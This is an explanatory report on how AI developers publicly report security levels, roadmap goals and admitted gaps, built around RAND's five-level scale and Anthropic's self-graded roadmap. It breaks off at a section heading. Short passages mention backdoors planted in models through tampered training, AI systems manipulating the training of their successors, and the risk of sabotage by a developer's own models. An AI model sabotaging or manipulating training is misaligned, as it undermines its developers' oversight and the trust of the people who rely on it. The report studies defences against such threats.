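# How AI developers publicly report security gaps and progress on security roadmaps

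## What AI developers protect, from whom, and how security levels are defined

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to protect those models from theft and tampering. Since 2023, several of them have published safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. Some now also report which protections they plan to improve and by when, how much of that work they have finished, and sometimes where their security still falls short of what they think it should be.

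Much of the vocabulary for describing AI developers' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation. The study sorts attackers and defences into five levels, and both developers and their critics use that scale.

### What an attacker could take or spoil

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them gets the model while avoiding nearly all the expense of making it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run a stolen copy. The architecture is the model's design before training, which is hard to keep secret and may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about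 every 750 words. The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the best models of their day as having leaked irreversibly by 2024.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a security team has a fair chance of spotting an unauthorized transfer. Most people who use a model never need to read the raw file, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model but resists copying.

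Algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to these secrets. They are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give away a valuable one in a short conversation. Protecting them matters because better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

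A thief also gains different things from stealing weights than from stealing a training method. Stolen weights provide one model that can be used immediately, whereas a stolen method provides no model but can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who stole it before publication could have made each later generation of its own models more useful. The researchers use a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, and accept that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A company's claim to have reached "level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which asset it covers.

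Some attackers would rather change a model than copy it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. Someone who can tamper with training could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the attacker triggers it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in a war. These would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for them.

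The tampering could also start inside the company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers of very advanced AI have controls strong enough to constrain everyone, including the chief executive. It also considers the possibility that AI systems used heavily at an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors.

RAND's 2024 security levels address the theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. They do not directly cover integrity, which the study sets aside as a separate subject, so a company could in principle score well while an intruder secretly altered its training data.

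### Five attackers, five levels

RAND defined its security levels by type of attacker. It described five classes of operation, each with a rough headcount, duration and budget, and assessed which of 38 attack methods each class could carry out. The methods range from exploiting outdated software, through bribery and extortion, to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and used their estimates to score the feasibility of each method for each class from 1 to 5. It generally placed each defence in the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, meaning a score above 1.

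A security level therefore combines a claim about which attackers a system is likely to withstand with the minimum measures RAND judged necessary to make it. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists RAND's attacker classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged, and a couple of typical controls for each level.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Typical controls |
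|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; an insider-threat programme |
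| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects weights while in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

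The steps between levels are uneven. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL3 than at SL2, and SL3 is also the first level to cover insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could misuse it or be pressured into misusing it. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, because no measures at that level are designed to stop them.

The attacker's budget is only ten times larger at SL4 than at SL3, but the attacker also has state backing, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for less capable attackers, so a company that moves up to SL4 has to defend against methods it could ignore at SL3. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, whereas the SL5 class covers only their few highest-priority operations.

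RAND worded the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the rest, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, where an SL4 system "can likely thwart" them. At the time, RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to get there. One reason is that a commercial model has to be online. RAND did not believe off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and the special hardware for serving customers at SL5 did not yet exist.

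Nevo later judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the priority operations of the most capable states. Building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, by Nevo's estimate, and is unlikely to happen without the US government. A first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026.

A company that says it has reached SL2 is making a fairly definite claim, but a claim to SL4 depends much more on whose judgement one trusts. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they disagreed mostly over details. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made attacking it a priority. RAND did not offer its lists as a complete standard or a compliance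 regime, and it described grading real systems against them as "a challenging and even controversial task".

### Capability thresholds

RAND did not say which models need which security level. Developers decide that in their safety frameworks by setting capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer says it needs stronger protections.

The theft of a model that can do little more than write passable essays mostly hurts its owner. But if a stolen model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the thief gets that help without the safeguards around the public version, and more dangerous people have a reason to steal it. The developer therefore tests each new model for the dangerous ability and applies the stronger security requirement if the result is positive.

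Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from February 2026, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic addresses this risk with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections it activated in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that month, describes such packages as sets of technical and operational measures.

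Anthropic's ASL-3 includes measures against misuse by customers, among them classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Its security measures aim to protect the model's weights from most attackers, but not from the best-resourced states. ASL-3 is broader than RAND's similarly named SL3, which describes only how strong a thief the system should withstand.

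At higher levels, Anthropic does use RAND's scale. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, since a developer that stopped to build defences might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic has since updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the section of industry-wide recommendations.

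OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, while a Critical model can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

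The thresholds also differ in when protections must be ready. OpenAI requires security controls while a High model is in development, and before release it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, those safeguards must also work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The security controls for High include multifactor login, strict limits on who can access a model, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. Given this list, Nevo went too far in complaining that OpenAI commits to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes at this threshold. But OpenAI does not say which class of attacker the controls should defeat, so outsiders cannot easily place "High" on RAND's scale. In April 2025, OpenAI listed no controls for Critical. It said instead that further development should halt until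 it had specified controls that would meet a Critical standard.

That case arose when OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the first time it had put any model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had tightened isolation around its internal work on Astra and similar models and had encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

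### Posture, target and gap

An organisation's security posture is the set of protections it has in place at a given time. Its target posture is the set it needs for models of a given capability, according to the organisation itself or an outside standard. The security gap is the difference between the two.

Larkfield, an invented firm, is at SL2 in January. Its policy calls for SL3 by 30 June because it expects its next model to cross a threshold for biological weapons around then. It still lacks a copy-resistant interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme and a second independent layer of defence, which together make up its security gap. By April it has built the interface and can truthfully report progress, but it is still at SL2 because a disgruntled engineer who cannot get through the interface may find another way to the weights. RAND makes the general point that extra spending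 against one kind of attack does not make up for a weakness elsewhere.

Now suppose that tests in May show the model has already crossed the threshold. Larkfield's defences have not weakened and the June date still stands, but the firm's own policy now requires SL3 for a model it protects only at SL2. If an outside body thinks such a model needs SL4, the gap is larger when measured against that target, even though the defences are the same.

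## Commitments, goals, status claims and admitted gaps

Larkfield, the invented firm with SL2 defences and a policy that calls for SL3, could describe its position to the public in four ways. It could promise not to train its next model until it reaches SL3. It could announce a plan to reach SL3 by 30 June and promise to report whether it did. It could state that it is at SL2. Or it could admit that it already has a model that needs more protection than it gets. All four could be true on the same day, but a reader would learn something different from each.

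### Four kinds of statement

In a binding commitment, a developer promises not to train or release a model until certain protections are in place. In May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient protections. But such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

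A graded goal is a public target that the developer promises to report on but does not bind itself to meet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of one from February 2026 about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding them. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method that was at least as good as all the bounty's participants together at finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and marked the goal complete in October 2026. This goal is about misuse by customers, but Anthropic's security goals are on the same roadmap.

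A status claim describes a developer's current security. In August 2025, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, claimed that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The claim appears in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 AI Lab Watch article by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks and criticises AI companies' safety practices.

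An admitted gap is a developer's statement that its current security falls short of its target. OpenAI admitted one in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools.

### Five questions to ask of each

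Five questions help to tell these statements apart, and to show how much each one is worth:

1. Which attacker does the developer name? "Protected against theft" could refer to a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service.
2. What would count as meeting it? A reader needs some event or test that would settle the matter.
3. By what date? For a status claim, this becomes the date on which the claim was true.
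4. What follows from failure? The developer might have to stop training, or it might only have to publish a bad grade.
5. Who grades it? Usually the developer does, sometimes with outside auditors or reviewers.

If Larkfield announced that it "takes security extremely seriously", it would answer none of those questions, and nothing that happened later could show the statement to be wrong.

A goal can also have a clear test that measures the wrong thing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came with a goal to launch "moonshot R&D" projects seeking unprecedented levels of information security. Anthropic could meet it by starting the projects, whether or not they improved security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had started them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The jailbreak goal was more demanding because it required a result. But Anthropic itself judged whether it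 had met that goal, so outsiders had to trust its scoring.

### How the developers' texts compare

The table applies the questions to five texts. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rely on Stein-Perlman's 2025 articles on AI Lab Watch, and either company may have changed its wording since.

| Text | Attacker named | What counts as meeting it | Date | If the developer falls short | Who grades |
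|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Most attackers, including organised cybercrime; not states that target the company, nor sophisticated insiders | The ASL-3 standard, which the policy sets out in detail | When a model crosses the threshold | No training or deployment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards (2026) | Varies by goal; the industry-wide recommendations refer to RAND's SL4 | A test for each goal | Target dates on a roadmap | A public grade | Anthropic; outsiders review its Risk Reports in some circumstances |
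| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "External and internal adversaries", of no stated strength | A list of practices for High; nothing specified for Critical | During development | For Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice; outside auditors check controls |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, as AI Lab Watch described it (2025) | RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 | Controls "generally aligned" with the RAND level | When a model reaches the matching capability level | Nothing; the levels are recommendations | No accountability mechanism |
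| xAI's status claim, as AI Lab Watch reported it (August 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | "Appropriate" security standards | Already met, according to xAI | Nothing stated | xAI, which published no justification |

Google DeepMind specified most clearly which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, because it used RAND's scale of security levels (SLs). It recommended roughly SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, and lower levels for less capable systems. But it repeatedly stressed that these were only recommendations, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did too.

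In August 2025, Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, the level its framework recommended for the model it had just released. Stein-Perlman found this entirely believable but thought SL2 was not enough. The company had said that the model might have dangerous biological capabilities, and he argued that such models need SL3 because criminals could otherwise steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind therefore met its own standard but fell one level short of his. He found xAI's more ambitious claim very implausible, and noted that even Google does not claim to be that secure. He also pointed to press reports, from the day xAI made the claim, that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, though that is weak evidence about how well xAI guards its weights.

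OpenAI has the opposite problem to Google DeepMind. It attached a severe consequence to its highest threshold, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, argues that OpenAI's security principles are too general for anyone to work out a security level from them. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI stood slightly above SL2.

The halt at the Critical threshold also depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement, because OpenAI writes the standard for ending it. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The leaders make the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

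OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the text on 18 August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and OpenAI's announcement that day gave no date for the new version. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. It appears not to have released a newer version by early December. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but a reader in 2025 could easily have understood it as a commitment.

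A second document does little to fill these gaps. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The security chapter covers encrypting model weights, requiring more than one person to approve access to them, and screening staff. It also cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It lists insiders as a threat, but does not say how capable an outside attacker the controls should stop and sets no target dates for improvements.

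Even the firmest of these texts allowed exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker protections if competitors went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. It would have to confirm that a rival had done so, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI had no such clause.

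### From required safeguards to graded goals

Before version 3.0, Anthropic treated important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. When it announced that version on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the plans on its new roadmap as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than "hard commitments". It made the change partly because it thought one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone.

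The requirements Anthropic kept concern reporting. It must publish a roadmap and report its progress on it. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report, which assesses its models' dangers and the protections in place. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the Risk Report, with access to all or nearly all of the passages Anthropic removes from the public version. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, can also request an outside review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic can still miss every security goal on the roadmap without having to stop training.

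How much Anthropic gave up depends on the level of protection. It had defined ASL-3 in detail and put it into practice, so a binding commitment at that level was specific. For ASL-4, the next level up, Anthropic dropped a binding promise in its 2025 policy to protect against theft by "state-level adversaries", the details of which it had not yet written. Stein-Perlman thought that, without more of a plan, this promise was hardly better than asking for trust. A dated goal with a clear test is easier to check than a binding commitment to an undefined standard, though the company loses less by missing it.

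Version 3.0 also made admitting gaps a regular part of Anthropic's reporting. The company says its Risk Reports will address any gaps between its current measures and its recommendations for the whole industry. Stein-Perlman had made a similar request in 2025, asking each company to say what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to say openly whenever it fell below that.

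### The May 2025 change to ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard listed attackers it did not cover. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, willingly or not. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders in general as well as state-compromised ones. Later that month, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4, and said it was highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights.

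On its web page of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as "a minor revision" to a footnote. The entry gives no reason for the change and refers readers to a longer changelog at the end of the policy.

Stein-Perlman thought the change was far from minor. The exclusion applied to insiders who could request access to systems that process model weights, and he suspected that many people could. He also argued that many outside attackers can hack an employee, so if the company is vulnerable to many of its employees, it is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

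That argument is partly right, but a hacked employee differs somewhat from a dishonest one. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 security that would require anyone who wanted access to the weights to use a physical authentication device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. A dishonest engineer has the device, knows which justifications sound normal and can ask a colleague they have worked with for years to approve the request. Someone who has hacked the engineer's laptop from another country may have none of these advantages. These controls could stop many hackers even if they failed against the engineer, so Anthropic's claim about outside attackers could still be true despite the exclusion. That depends on how well the controls work, which readers cannot judge from the wording of the standard.

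The exclusion affects comparisons with RAND's scale because SL3 covers insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 as amended and still fall short of SL3.

Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Anthropic noticing, as the deadline approached, that it had promised more than it intended. Anthropic had handled earlier problems more openly. In October 2024 it listed several requirements of its own policy that it had not fully met. For example, it disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic loosened the standard before it applied to any model, so there was no miss to report.

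If Stein-Perlman guessed right, the old wording would have obliged Anthropic to hold back its new model. A company has a strong reason to redefine a binding standard it cannot meet. It has less reason to redefine a graded goal, because it can miss the goal, say so and carry on.

### OpenAI's promised summaries

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would "require" certain security practices for High models, including regular validation of its controls by outside auditors. It also said that security findings, remediation efforts and key metrics from audits would be periodically shared inside the company and "summarized publicly", which should make the promise easy to check. The practice has been due since at least July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and said the system might have dangerous biological capabilities.

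Several OpenAI publications come close to being such a summary. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* mentions access controls, penetration testing and a bug bounty, but OpenAI released it in February 2025, two months before making the promise. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 refers to SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It does not report what the auditors found.

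OpenAI's post of 18 August 2026 comes closest. In it, the company describes how it isolated risky workloads from the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But OpenAI was responding to an incident and to Astra's abilities, and the post contains no audit results. In November, OpenAI announced a further round of security testing with Cathedral, an outside firm, but the testing had not yet taken place.

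None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise, and the wording would make that hard to prove. OpenAI did not say how often "periodically" meant, what a summary had to contain or who would check that summaries were published. Stein-Perlman called the promise nice but fuzzy, and said that OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before. If OpenAI had promised to publish the main findings of each outside audit within 90 days, anyone who knew the audit dates could check whether it had done so.

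## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record

Anthropic switched to graded goals in February 2026 and took responsibility for publicly grading its own progress. By early December, it had closed seven goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, still had five open, and had marked none as missed.

### How the roadmap works

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the roadmap's goals should be "ambitious but achievable", and the company must set new ones as it achieves them. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) and public policy. Security here includes protecting models from sabotage and manipulation as well as theft, so it covers tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out.

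Anthropic wants the public deadlines to work as a "forcing function", an arrangement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Security improvements often need several departments to cooperate, and Anthropic concedes that these improvements can clash with its immediate commercial priorities. It also hopes that other developers will publish similar goals.

Each goal has a target date, and some also have a stated confidence level. In February, Anthropic was "highly confident" that it could start its first security research projects by April, but had only moderate confidence in its plan to automate the search for jailbreaks. These confidence levels make the later grades more informative, because a company that misses a goal it was sure of has misjudged its abilities or priorities. When Anthropic set follow-up goals for the security projects in April, it gave no confidence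 level and warned that it might put one of them aside.

Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its roadmap on the roadmap page, with 12 entries between 2 April and 19 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the old wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so readers can check the company's descriptions of its edits. In July, for instance, Anthropic said it had "clarified" when it must update the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The 90-day limit used to run from an internal update but now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which will usually be later.

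The log also records that Anthropic corrected the deadline for a security project on 29 July. Its list of goals as of 5 May had given the date as 15 September, but the project was due on 30 September (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic can change the goals whenever it likes. It says only that it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders will struggle to hold it to that, because a company that is behind on one project can nearly always say it put another first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's fundamental design principle was flexibility, so he paid less attention to its exact wording.

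Anthropic publishes a redacted roadmap and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It says it removes passages partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. The public therefore has to trust that a published grade matches the complete goal, which staff can check for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report and to aim to give a reason, but it sets no such rule for the roadmap.

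Every Risk Report must also cover changes to the roadmap and any goals that Anthropic failed to meet. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had nothing to review because the roadmap was new. Anthropic published the second on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That 30-day gap is the longest the policy allows. This report was the first with roadmap changes to explain, including a security deadline that Anthropic had moved in May. The grades Anthropic awarded in October should appear in the next report, due by mid-February 2027.

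### Every goal since February

Anthropic labels the first four goals in the table "Security" and the fifth "Cross-cutting", although much of the fifth also concerns security.

| Goal | Original date | Revised date | Outcome | Anthropic's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Started two projects | Completed, logged 2 April |
| Mock secure research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Built prototypes and an inventory of controls; did little on physical security | "Broadly achieved the substantive components"; "Completed" in the archive |
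| Provable inference prototype | 30 September 2026 | None | Built a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Leveling up across the board | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; two areas added in October | None yet |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
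| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished the report on 29 March; decided in May against a follow-up goal | Completed |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Kept the public text current; did less adversarial testing than planned | Retired on 19 October without an overall grade |
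| A roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Published its Advanced AI Framework | Fulfilled, logged 8 July |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open; set in October | None yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open; set in October | None yet |

Anthropic moved only one date, ten days before the deadline. A company that can postpone a goal just before it is due will rarely have to record a failure. Anthropic came closest to recording one with its Constitution goal. It admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing new. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would work best.

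The evidence behind the grades varies a lot. For red-teaming, Anthropic ran its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounty against three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other, and it took a day or two, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Readers can challenge a result this specific, for example because the goal covered chemical and biological weapons but the comparison used only the biological filters. None of the security grades came with measurements of this kind.

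As of 24 November, Anthropic had logged nothing on the page after 19 October. The page still had a passage dated 22 February describing the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low", although the company had raised its rating for that kind of risk to "low" in its August Risk Report.

### The moonshot projects, version by version

In February, Anthropic said that it might one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, and that it wanted to explore unconventional defences. It listed seven candidate projects, including a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, and a pilot in which even researchers would use models only through software interfaces and never handle the raw weights. It said it would start one to three of the projects by 1 April and set further goals for each. It thought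 it should be able to answer each project's main questions within six months.

On 2 April, Anthropic logged this goal as complete and named two projects. One was the mock research environment from the original list. The other, provable inference, was an addition, which the goal had allowed for.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Suppose an intruder replaces the model on Larkfield's servers with a copy that contains a backdoor, and nobody notices because its answers look normal. With provable inference, the system would sign each output in a way that ties it to one set of weights, and the backdoored copy's outputs would fail the signature check. Provable inference protects a model's integrity, so achieving it would not move Anthropic up RAND's scale.

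The mock environment was meant to show how extreme security would affect researchers' productivity. It would simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with a few controlled channels for remote connections and matching physical security. Phase 1 was mostly planning. By 15 May, Anthropic would list the components it needed and prepare a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and it would decide on next steps within two weeks.

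On 5 May, Anthropic moved Phase 1 to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources to speed up "Leveling up across the board", its broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the short run. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. RAND's SL5 calls for keeping weights on such a network. Anthropic kept Phase 1 going, hoping to reach a better-grounded view.

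This may well have been the right choice, since ordinary weaknesses are often easier to exploit than exotic ones. But readers cannot check whether the broader programme benefited, because Anthropic left the programme's target date at 1 July 2027 and included no progress figures for it in the log.

### How a strict grader would mark them

On 19 October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the mock environment goal. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had also explored which systems would take longest to change if it moved to air-gapped operation, with no connection to outside networks. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

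A strict grader would take the wording of the goals piece by piece:

| What the goals called for | What Anthropic reported | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of needed components | An inventory of needed controls, some of which it had begun to put into production | Met |
| A preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | Tests of productivity cost and work on the slowest systems to change, with no results published | Probably met, but not shown |
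| A decision on next steps within two weeks | Putting the controls into production | Met, if Anthropic decided by 14 October |
| Simulated isolated networks with limited remote connections | Prototype environments and preparation for air-gapped operation | Partly shown |
| Physical security to match | Not a focus | Not met |
| A prototype of provable inference | A prototype running on production systems | Met |

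The description of the whole project included physical security, but Phase 1 required only the inventory, the analysis and the decision. Anthropic could therefore claim a pass on Phase 1, four and a half months after the first deadline, and it also built prototypes that Phase 1 did not require. But the whole project was unfinished. "Broadly achieved" is a fair if generous description of that result, but the archive's "Completed" would mislead anyone who read only the status line.

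Guards, locked rooms and searches at the door slow people down, and software tests cannot measure by how much. If the mock environment leaves out these physical measures, it will probably make extreme security look less disruptive than it is.

Anthropic also seems to have changed its view of isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible soon, but in October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Both statements may hold, since an isolated environment for running models could be much more limited than an isolated network for the whole company. Anthropic did not say whether its view had changed.

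Anthropic graded provable inference more firmly, and with better reason. The goal was a prototype by 30 September, and Anthropic built one. It also began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write), which revealed one rare and harmless integrity fault. It now calls the project "inference verification", because it thinks it can get high assurance in several ways and the old name suggested only one. A prototype that works on real traffic is solid progress. However, Anthropic gave no figures for how reliably the prototype would detect altered weights, including when a skilled attacker is trying to evade it.

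### "Leveling up across the board"

With the moonshots closed, "Leveling up across the board" is the only goal on the roadmap still labeled "Security". Anthropic has a list of key improvements across many areas and aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. It says this would greatly harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its model weights and training.

Anthropic justifies the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. That argument fits poorly with a target of a strong majority. If Larkfield finishes 16 of 20 planned improvements, most people would accept that as a strong majority. But if one of the four unfinished improvements is the copy-resistant interface to its weights, a thief can still copy the weights despite the 16 it finished.

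There are sensible reasons for the allowance. Anthropic wrote the goal more than a year before its deadline, and some of the items may prove pointless or obsolete by then. A company that had to finish everything would also be tempted to list only easy items. The eventual grade will be much more informative if Anthropic says, even in general terms, what kinds of improvements it left undone.

In October, Anthropic added goals in two areas, data centre physical security and platform security. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and increases its "bare-metal" deployments, in which its software runs directly on physical machines rather than on virtual ones. A company that rents ordinary cloud services leaves much of the work of guarding buildings and securing basic systems to its supplier, but Anthropic has to do more of this itself as it takes over more of the hardware.

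Anthropic largely skipped physical security in the mock environment, but on the day it graded that environment, it again made physical security a goal, this time for real buildings. It kept the July 2027 date despite the extra work. That date is after early 2027, when Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of whole research teams.

### What the Risk Reports say about the protection of weights

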